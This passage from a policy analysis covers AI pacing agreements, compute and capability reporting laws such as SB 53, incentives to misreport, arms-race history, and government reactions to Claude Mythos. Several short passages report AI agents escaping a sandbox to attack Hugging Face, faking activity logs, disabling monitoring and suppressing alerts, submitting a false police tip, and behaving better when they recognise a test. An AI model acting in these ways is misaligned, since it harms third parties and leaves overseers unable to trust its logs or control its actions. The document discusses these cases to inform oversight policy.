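A limit on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open-weight models to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply so directly, especially once companies had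 a reason to focus entirely on the later stages of training.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 76. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 0.76. If the other uses 130, its loss per token is 0.58, and it appears to have passed a limit of 0.68 that neither model has reached. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

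Deliberate gaming is a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model which never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. A perplexity limit would also leave companies free to discover better training methods and save them for later. Anyone who stole those methods, or any company that broke the agreement, could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would do more good than harm, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

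The lack of a common scale has one advantage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A competitor can see that the other company has sped up, but cannot tell from the curves alone which is ahead. In the race models' terms, the curves show conduct while partly concealing position. A shared dataset would make a common limit enforceable, but would also remove this protection.

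### How long a report can wait

Suppose a developer starts training a model in October, begins using it internally in January and releases it in July. The table shows when rivals would learn of the model from public reports, assuming quarterly reports cover ongoing training runs.

| Report due | Time rivals remain unaware | Notice before release |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 9 months |
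| Each quarter | Up to 3 months | At least 6 months |
| At first internal use | 3 months | 6 months |
| At release | 9 months | None |

The months in the middle column protect the developer's lead from pursuit if it has broken no agreement, but they are a head start gained by cheating if the training run breached an agreed limit. With a single public report, an earlier due date would shorten both the protection and the head start. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether restraint could survive nine months of concealment depends on how dangerous it is to break it.

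Progress has also sped up, so more of it now goes unreported during a lag of the same length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic seems to have made half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. At that pace, nine months of ordinary progress could go unreported in the three months between quarterly reports. Reports due at release can be delayed further if officials hold a model back, and ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases using unspecified criteria.

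The information a developer can report also changes over time. Before training, it knows its plans and its computing budget but not what the model will be able to do. By release it has full test results, but rivals can then run many tests themselves. A drafter could therefore require reports on conduct early, so that a breach is exposed quickly, and reports on capability later, so that the size of a developer's lead stays private for longer.

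Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a report on conduct of this kind. Companies would log every computing job and publish the share of their compute that goes to each use. In their illustration, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research when it is not pacing itself and 20% when it is. Rivals could see whether a company had slowed down without seeing what its models could do. Dean and Larsen think basic logs would be too easy to manipulate, but stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more. A company outside any pacing agreement might also provoke its rivals by publishing a rise in the share it uses for capabilities research, the danger that Charnock and colleagues identified.

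### Quarterly reports on automated research

In October 2026 ARI proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI's August blueprint had already set out detailed terms. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government, using metrics that officials could audit and describing how well humans oversee the automated work. They would report any material change within four business days. The government would publish only an annual report that combined the companies' figures.

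The blueprint covers companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Like the FRONTIER Act, it counts spending, so it would reach research-heavy companies with little revenue.

A rival would learn nothing from the existence of a routine filing, as with California's quarterly summaries. A leaked four-day notice would reveal far more, because a company sends one only when something important has changed. The company first decides what is material, although the government could order an examination if it had reason to doubt that decision.

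Under the blueprint, officials would hear of a sudden jump in automation within days, while other developers might wait a year for a combined figure that did not identify the company responsible. Like the state laws, the blueprint would therefore do little to help companies hold each other to an agreed pace. The annual figure might even unsettle them, because after a sharp rise in the industry's average, a company that had held back would know that at least one competitor had not, and might suspect them all.

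## Incentives to misreport and the record of compliance

Ding's model rules out lies by assuming that a developer without evidence of a hazard cannot fake any. Real reporting laws do not guarantee honesty. Companies choose their own tests, write their own reports and often hold the only records that could prove a report wrong.

### Who gains from a misleading report

| Form of misreporting | What a leader gains | What a laggard gains |
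|---|---|---|
| Understating capability | Avoids extra duties and pursuit by rivals | Stays below a reporting threshold, or catches up unnoticed |
| Overstating capability | Attracts investors, and may persuade distant rivals to give up | Keeps investors and staff who might go to the leader, and may win official support |
| Testing too little | Finds nothing that would delay a release | Saves time and computing power it needs to catch up |
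| Filing late or vaguely | Keeps the size of its lead private for longer | Hides shortcuts until it has caught up |

A leader with a close rival has the strongest incentive to understate its capabilities, because in a one-shot race it loses heavily once both can see how small the gap is. Laggards are more tempted to overstate theirs, but this is a risky way to scare off competitors, because a laggard that exaggerates enough to look like a close second may instead prompt the leader to cut its precautions.

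A company may also exaggerate to investors how much its models are changing its research while understating it to officials. Regulators can check for this with little effort by comparing the company's safety filings with what it tells shareholders.

Vague reports are the hardest to punish. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standard for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably comply with a document that tells officials very little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related problem, "safetywashing", in which a company looks safer by publishing information or meeting formal metrics that do little for actual safety. The paper suggests that selective disclosure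 is harder to sustain when a model's documentation, usage policy and licence all have to agree.

### When a false report pays

A false report pays when

G > p × F,

where G is what the company gains from it, p is the chance that someone detects it, and F is the penalty. Under SB 53, F is at most $1 million per violation, enforceable by the state's attorney general, as the law firm O’Melveny notes. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, roughly the smallest that the act can fine, takes in that much every 18 hours.

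Suppose that an honest report would delay a new model by 30 days, that the model would earn extra profit at a yearly rate of 10% of the company's revenue, and that a lie has a 25% chance of being discovered.

| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from avoiding the delay | $4.1 million | $164 million |
| Expected fine at SB 53's maximum | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |
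| Expected fine at 3% of turnover, as in the EU | $3.75 million | $150 million |

With these numbers, a company profits from lying under SB 53 even if it is certain to be caught. Under the EU's maximum fine, lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 27%, whatever the company's size, because the fine grows with turnover.

If a court treated the same false claim in a framework, a release report and four quarterly summaries as six violations, the maximum fine under SB 53 would be $6 million. That would deter the smaller company if detection were certain, but not if the chance of detection were 25%. A company caught lying would also lose customers and staff, which might hurt it more than any fine. But a developer that expects an enormous prize for being first would value 30 days at far more than a month of extra profit.

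Courts can sometimes make a company hand over its profits from breaking the law. If that were the only sanction, lying would still be profitable on average, because the company would keep the gain whenever it wasn't caught. To deter lying, an additional fine would have to exceed G(1 − p)/p, where G is the gain and p is the chance of detection. At a 25% chance of detection, that is three times the gain, or about $12 million for the smaller company.

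A regulator can also encourage offenders to confess by fining them slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed that offenders then confess, deterrence hardly changes, and the regulator spends less on investigations. With a $1 million fine and a 25% chance of detection, the reduced fine would have to be under $250,000. But a developer that confesses may also face lawsuits and fall behind its rivals. If those would cost it $2 million, it would stay silent even if the state waived the fine, so the full fine must be large for a discount to work.

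### Reporting duties that discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that firms learn more about their products' dangers when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad news. This can make voluntary disclosure better for society, even though mandatory disclosure is better for any given set of findings. Ding raises the same concern, citing a newer comparison of the two systems by Friehe and Schulte (2026).

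Tougher enforcement does not remove the problem. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that pays for information about its product and may face a fine if it conceals what it learns. In the model, stricter enforcement makes selective reporting less attractive but also leads the firm to seek less information.

In a hypothetical case, a test costs a company $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a hazard. If the company finds one, it can fix it before release and save $10 million. Publishing the finding would cost the company $8 million because it would lose customers and help rivals move faster, while hiding it would risk a $12 million fine.

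| Rule | Cheapest response to finding a hazard | Expected profit from testing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports, 25% chance of detection | Hide it (expected fine $3 million) | $0.4 million | Company tests, fixes the hazard and hides it |
| Public reports, 75% chance of detection | Publish it ($8 million) | −$0.6 million | Company does not test |
| Confidential reports costing $2 million, 25% chance of detection | Report it ($2 million) | $0.6 million | Company tests, fixes the hazard and reports it |

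In this example, strict enforcement of public reporting does worst, because the hazard goes undiscovered and stays in the product. Making reports less damaging to the developer works better than raising the chance of detection. A law could instead require specific tests, but officials would then have to judge whether the developer had made a serious effort to find hazards.

### The first year of SB 53

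After nearly a year of SB 53, the public still cannot tell how well companies comply with it, partly because the most informative filings are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services also told the hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", so on the state's reading, OpenAI was not legally required to report it. The act excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the act, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes.

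SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the first prominent allegation of a breach came in February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with that rating, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place before release.

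OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, though it said it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on proxies. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

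The complaint remains an allegation, and much of it depends on how to read a document that OpenAI wrote. OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that came out with the model, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish changes to a framework. A stricter rule could require them to publish any change before releasing a model that relies on it.

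On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had published only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face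 hack*, 2026).

These claims are also unproven. If the numbers are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents, but keeping the rest private is not the same as filing a false report. Bonta relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, and argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. The claim about the subpoenas matters more for the design of reporting rules, because a confidential channel is of little use if a company also withholds the details from officials.

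Disputes over benchmark scores mostly fall outside these laws. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the released version later ranked 32nd. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but LMArena said Meta's reading of the leaderboard's policy did not match what it expected from developers. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the model on test questions. The public record does not establish that Meta intended to deceive.

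### Late discovery and honest mistakes

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On 9 October Anthropic published an account of unintended actions by its models on real websites. The company described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

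Nobody disputes the false tip or the two-month delay, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic deliberately concealed the incident. The delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to tell the police. Officials would need both figures to judge whether the company was slow to detect the incident or to report it.

Reporting deadlines do little about slow detection. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring has longer to report it. In the July attack, according to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. If companies had to report the dates of both the incident and its discovery, the reports would show which companies tend to notice incidents late.

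A developer can also pass on false information from its own model. Mission Local cites METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their activity logs. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If a model recognises a test and behaves better than it does in ordinary use, even honest staff will understate the risk. Once they know this happens, publishing their risk estimate without a warning is no longer an innocent error.

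### What Volkswagen's emissions tests showed

Volkswagen is a well-documented example of cheating on compulsory tests. US law required its cars to pass emissions tests in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, the company fitted diesel cars with software that detected these tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

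Independent researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the gap by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. For more than a year the company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

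The laboratory readings were accurate, so an auditor who repeated the official test would have confirmed them. An AI auditor who only reruns a developer's own tests could likewise miss different behaviour in ordinary use. The auditor also needs samples from ordinary use, or tests that neither the developer nor the model has seen. With AI, these checks matter even if everyone at the company is honest, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

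The Volkswagen comparison is imperfect because exhaust gas has a legal limit and an agreed unit of measurement, while dangerous capabilities have neither. American regulators could also refuse to approve Volkswagen's next cars, but no state AI law gives officials that power over a model.

### Audits, whistleblowers and liability

Audits raise the chance of detection, but evidence on disclosure backed by outside inspection is mixed. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites one study in which publishing food inspection results improved compliance with safety rules, and others in which similar schemes had no effect. It also warns that fear of lawsuits or retaliation can weaken an auditor's inquiry. Cost seems a smaller obstacle for large developers. The paper cites an average cost of $2.2 million for public companies to comply with US financial reporting rules, which would be less than 0.5% of revenue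 for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Whoever sets an audit's scope can limit what it finds. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed to cover only 18 days, even though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The investigators could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but not whether the company had ignored warnings. A law requiring companies to admit auditors would also need to set the scope of the audits.

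California may yet add such a duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly audits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that new rules Newsom ordered in September revive parts of that bill. But deterrence requires both audits and large enough penalties. In the earlier example, SB 53's fine for a single violation was too small to deter a lie even if an audit was certain to find it.

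Employees can reveal false reports that auditors miss. If each person who knows about a false report has an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that someone does is 23% with five such people and 40% with ten. With ten, the lie in the earlier example would no longer pay at the EU's maximum fine. Companies can respond by telling fewer people, so whistleblower protection has to extend beyond the safety team. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. An engineer on another team who saw colleagues alter a test result might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

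SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risks, how a company manages them and whether it follows its framework, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It does not cover ordinary claims about capability, so a company could inflate a benchmark score without breaching it. Consumer law can fill part of that gap. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each OpenAI defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum SB 53 fine. Florida's separate suit over ChatGPT alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, among other things, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

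Liability can also backfire. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and points to signs of this in cyber insurance. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. To identify such misreporting, investigators would need to know what staff knew when they signed a report. Disclosure rules could require developers to keep the raw output of every test, including abandoned ones, with the date staff first saw each result.

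## Confidential reports to home governments and racing between states

A confidential channel can keep a capability report from rival companies, but the government that receives it also has rivals. Ding's model, in which compulsory confidential reports did best, assumes that the recipient only helps defenders, but officials may also want their country to win the race. In Ding's example, a rival's pursuit adds twice as much accident risk as a confidential report removes. If a government's own push for speed added as much risk as a rival's pursuit, reporting would increase accident risk overall once the chance of such a push passed 50%, even with no leaks.

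### How officials and rival states might respond

Suppose a developer tells its government that it has a large lead, or that its lead is shrinking. Officials may decide that the technology is too important to leave to a company, so they fund it, classify it or take control of who can use it. A rival state notices that scientists have stopped publishing, budgets have grown and foreign staff have lost access. It sends spies to learn more, or assumes the worst and starts a larger programme of its own, which gives the first government a reason to go even faster.

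The same report could also calm officials. Without it, they depend on company boasts, rumours and worst-case estimates. Accurate information may show that there is no emergency. Officials could then let developers slow down, or open negotiations knowing what they would be giving up.

The calming effect is limited because a domestic report covers only one side of the race. Suppose officials think their best developer has a capability of 2, and that the rival state's best is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4. They would put the chance of being behind at 50%. If a report shows that their developer is at 3.5, the chance falls to 12.5%. If it shows 1, the chance rises to 75%. Officials who had overestimated their own side would be more frightened after an accurate report, and they would still be guessing about the rival.

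### The atomic bomb and the Cold War races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases. They sort the cases by whether capabilities were public and by how far the laggard was, or thought it was, behind a capable leader. Each entry gives the risk the laggard took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: the race for intercontinental missiles |
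| Public information | High: the space race | Low: states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race is their strongest example in favor of accurate information. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the US hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, the US had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

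But the US kept building missiles after it learned that the supposed gap did not exist. It had more than 1,000 by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' figures, so it built over nine-tenths of them after that discovery. Contracts and campaign promises made during the scare may explain some of the buildup. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, publicly announced how far ahead the US was. A year later Khrushchev was putting missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to catch up with the US and how much he wanted to protect Cuba.

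Sputnik, the first satellite, is an example of a public demonstration that started a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that its launch in October 1957 surprised American policymakers and led President Eisenhower to give new priority to Vanguard, a delayed satellite project. Vanguard's first launch attempt failed, and an Army rocket put up the first American satellite. Officials were less surprised by Sputnik than the public was, because they knew a Soviet launch was likely. Some welcomed the precedent of a satellite crossing other countries' territory because they were planning spy satellites. Much of the pressure for a crash effort came from Congress and the press, which suggests that the same news in a confidential report might have created less pressure.

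The two cases are hard to separate. They involved the same rivals in the same year, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the one Khrushchev was boasting about. Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless classify one case as public information with a small gap and the other as private information with a large gap. Someone who classified them differently could draw the opposite lesson.

South Africa fits its place in the table even less well. It secretly built six bombs between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the absence of a race to secrecy. They call the first bomb thermonuclear, but all six were simpler fission weapons, and no country with a similar arsenal was racing South Africa. The program was also not fully secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, the Soviet Union told the United States, and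 diplomatic pressure made South Africa abandon the test. The states that found out did not respond by racing, perhaps because they were so far ahead.

The atomic bomb is not in the table, but it is closer to the question of reporting to a home government. Scientists warned Washington privately, and fear of a German bomb led the government to start an enormous secret programme. Germany had given up on a crash effort in 1942. American intelligence officers found convincing evidence of this in late 1944, yet the project continued to its first test in July 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Einstein may have been right that he would have acted differently had he known the truth at the start. But by 1944 the programme had its own momentum, and the US was still at war with Japan.

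Secrecy also failed to keep the project from the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway describes how the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist inside the project, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test in 1949. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so espionage probably only sped up the Soviet programme.

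These cases show that each response is possible, but not how common either is. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations, and they differ in much more than information. Their outcomes also differ in kind. The model is about cutting precautions on each missile, which is different from building more missiles. For a real test, researchers would start with a complete list of military technology races and classify what each state knew before looking at what it did.

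### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Mythos Preview

The most relevant modern case is Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company told officials privately and then told the public, so nobody can fully separate the effects of the private disclosure from those of the public one.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the fault. Anthropic gave technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed, and test scores comparing Mythos with its earlier models. *Claude Mythos Preview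 Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

Anthropic held back the model and the details of flaws that attackers could still exploit. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Readers can't learn anything useful about the document from the hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the code and that the company had them in April. Eleven partner organisations, including Google and Microsoft, got access to the model for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Even this restricted release gave access to one of Anthropic's main competitors, Google.

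Before announcing Mythos, Anthropic briefed staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. The briefings covered both attack and defence. Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also discussed AI safety by telephone with the heads of leading technology companies about a week before the announcement. The press knew about that call within days of the release, so even the contact between officials and developers did not stay private for long.

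### How Washington responded

The first official response was defensive. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks to make sure they were preparing for attacks (Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026)). In Britain, the Bank of England's governor named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk on 15 April, and the Bank began arranging an emergency briefing for the eight largest banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*.

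Government agencies then wanted to use the model themselves. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, was using Mythos, while CISA had no access. The NSA was using it even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over limits on military use.

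On 12 June the Commerce Department then barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was the version for general use, with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off every user. The controls lasted until 30 June.

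By Anthropic's account, the order came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the researchers' finding revealed no new capability, and officials had overreacted to it. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have had another reason. In *China may have accessed Mythos*, O'Brien relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not check either explanation against its text.

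OpenAI showed officials its GPT-5.6 models before launch. At the government's request, it limited the first release, on 26 June, to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that voluntary disclosure had become a licensing system without any law to authorise it. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but these events support its description.

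Washington therefore took control after learning about a capability, as the pessimistic account predicts. But it used that control to delay releases and restrict access, and did not order developers to do research faster. A delayed release could still intensify a race, because the developer keeps using the model internally while rivals see less of it. A developer might also conclude that telling officials more leads to more restrictions, and disclose less next time.

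### How China and competing companies responded

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* found few who loudly doubted them. The consulting firm IDC's analysts in China worried less about the announcement than about exclusion from the group of partners, which would be first to get fixes for software that Chinese banks and power companies also use. They expected the gap in security technology to widen and thought China would have to develop its own. Another commentator argued that once developers stopped selling the best models, trailing companies could no longer learn from them.

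Chinese officials seem to have read the warning as news of a possible weapon. By August, people familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that Beijing feared an attack using Mythos and resented being denied even ordinary use of it, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Officials were drafting sanctions to use if Washington acted first. Anthropic's announcement had given them some reason for suspicion by arguing that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A defensive warning that also calls for national superiority is likely to sound threatening to a rival state.

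The two governments also moved towards talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm over Mythos in both capitals prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump visited China in May. China's foreign ministry later said that the two leaders had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). This supports the hopeful account, but the two governments shared a worry because Mythos was announced publicly rather than disclosed in a secret filing. If Washington alone had known about Mythos, Beijing would have had less reason to talk, unless its spies had found out.

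Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", but finds nothing in public records to establish that the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. The reports from China also do not identify a research programme that began because of Mythos. The disclosure clearly changed what governments said and feared, but its effect on the speed of research remains unknown.

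### Government testing and the federal task force

CAISI has tested American models before release for about two years under voluntary agreements. After Mythos, a second arrangement developed alongside this testing. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

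The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It also ties the access period to a planned release, so a developer could keep a model for internal research indefinitely without triggering the access period. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Anthropic has promised to provide early access to its models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and promptly report serious ways to bypass the safeguards.

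Britain also relies on voluntary access. Its AI Security Institute is part of the civilian science ministry and tests models from the leading American developers, but it also has ties to defence. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it also announced a partnership between the institute and the Defence Ministry's research laboratory. Even without this link, an American developer that reports to the institute is sharing information with a foreign government and no longer only with its own.

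In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force that reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among the task force's members. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says that at its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to produce answers. In a later article, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, Gold describes the task force's focus as using existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

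Trump also said the task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. The same officials will therefore consider both whether a model is dangerous and how to stay ahead of China. An intelligence chief is a reasonable choice for protecting secrets but is poorly placed to persuade Beijing that American safety reports are unrelated to national power.

### Safeguards on what a government does with reports

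One safeguard is to send reports to a civilian agency, which has less use for an offensive capability than the NSA does and whose interest in safety a rival state may find more believable. The agency would need enough staff to act on the reports. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April 2026, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. A civilian agency may also need classified knowledge of foreign hacking to judge how dangerous a model is. It could ask the NSA specific questions without sharing the whole report, though this would be slower.

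Another option is to limit how officials use the reports. The June order mentions confidentiality and restrictions on use, but it leaves the terms to a framework that the government has not published and gives developers no right they could enforce in court. A stronger rule would be a statute that let officials use a report to test safeguards, warn defenders and investigate violations, but not to plan cyberattacks or choose suppliers. Such a rule can control documents better than beliefs, because an official who has read that a company doubled its research speed will remember it when discussing budgets.

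Separating the recipient from military buyers would reduce that problem. In April, Anthropic and the White House both tried to keep the Pentagon dispute apart from the company's dealings with other departments, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). That separation depended on the people involved. A lasting one would assign different staff to receiving reports and to military buying, and require a written record whenever a report passed between them. It would still fail if both groups answered to a task force that included a Pentagon official. The separation might also do more to restrain Washington than to reassure Beijing, which could not observe it.

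Security against theft matters whatever the recipient does with the reports. The known losses have mostly come from companies. Anthropic accidentally leaked more than 500,000 lines of code in March 2026, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Government files would give spies another target, which might cover every leading developer. If six agencies held copies and each had an independent 3% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 17%, compared with 3% for a single agency.

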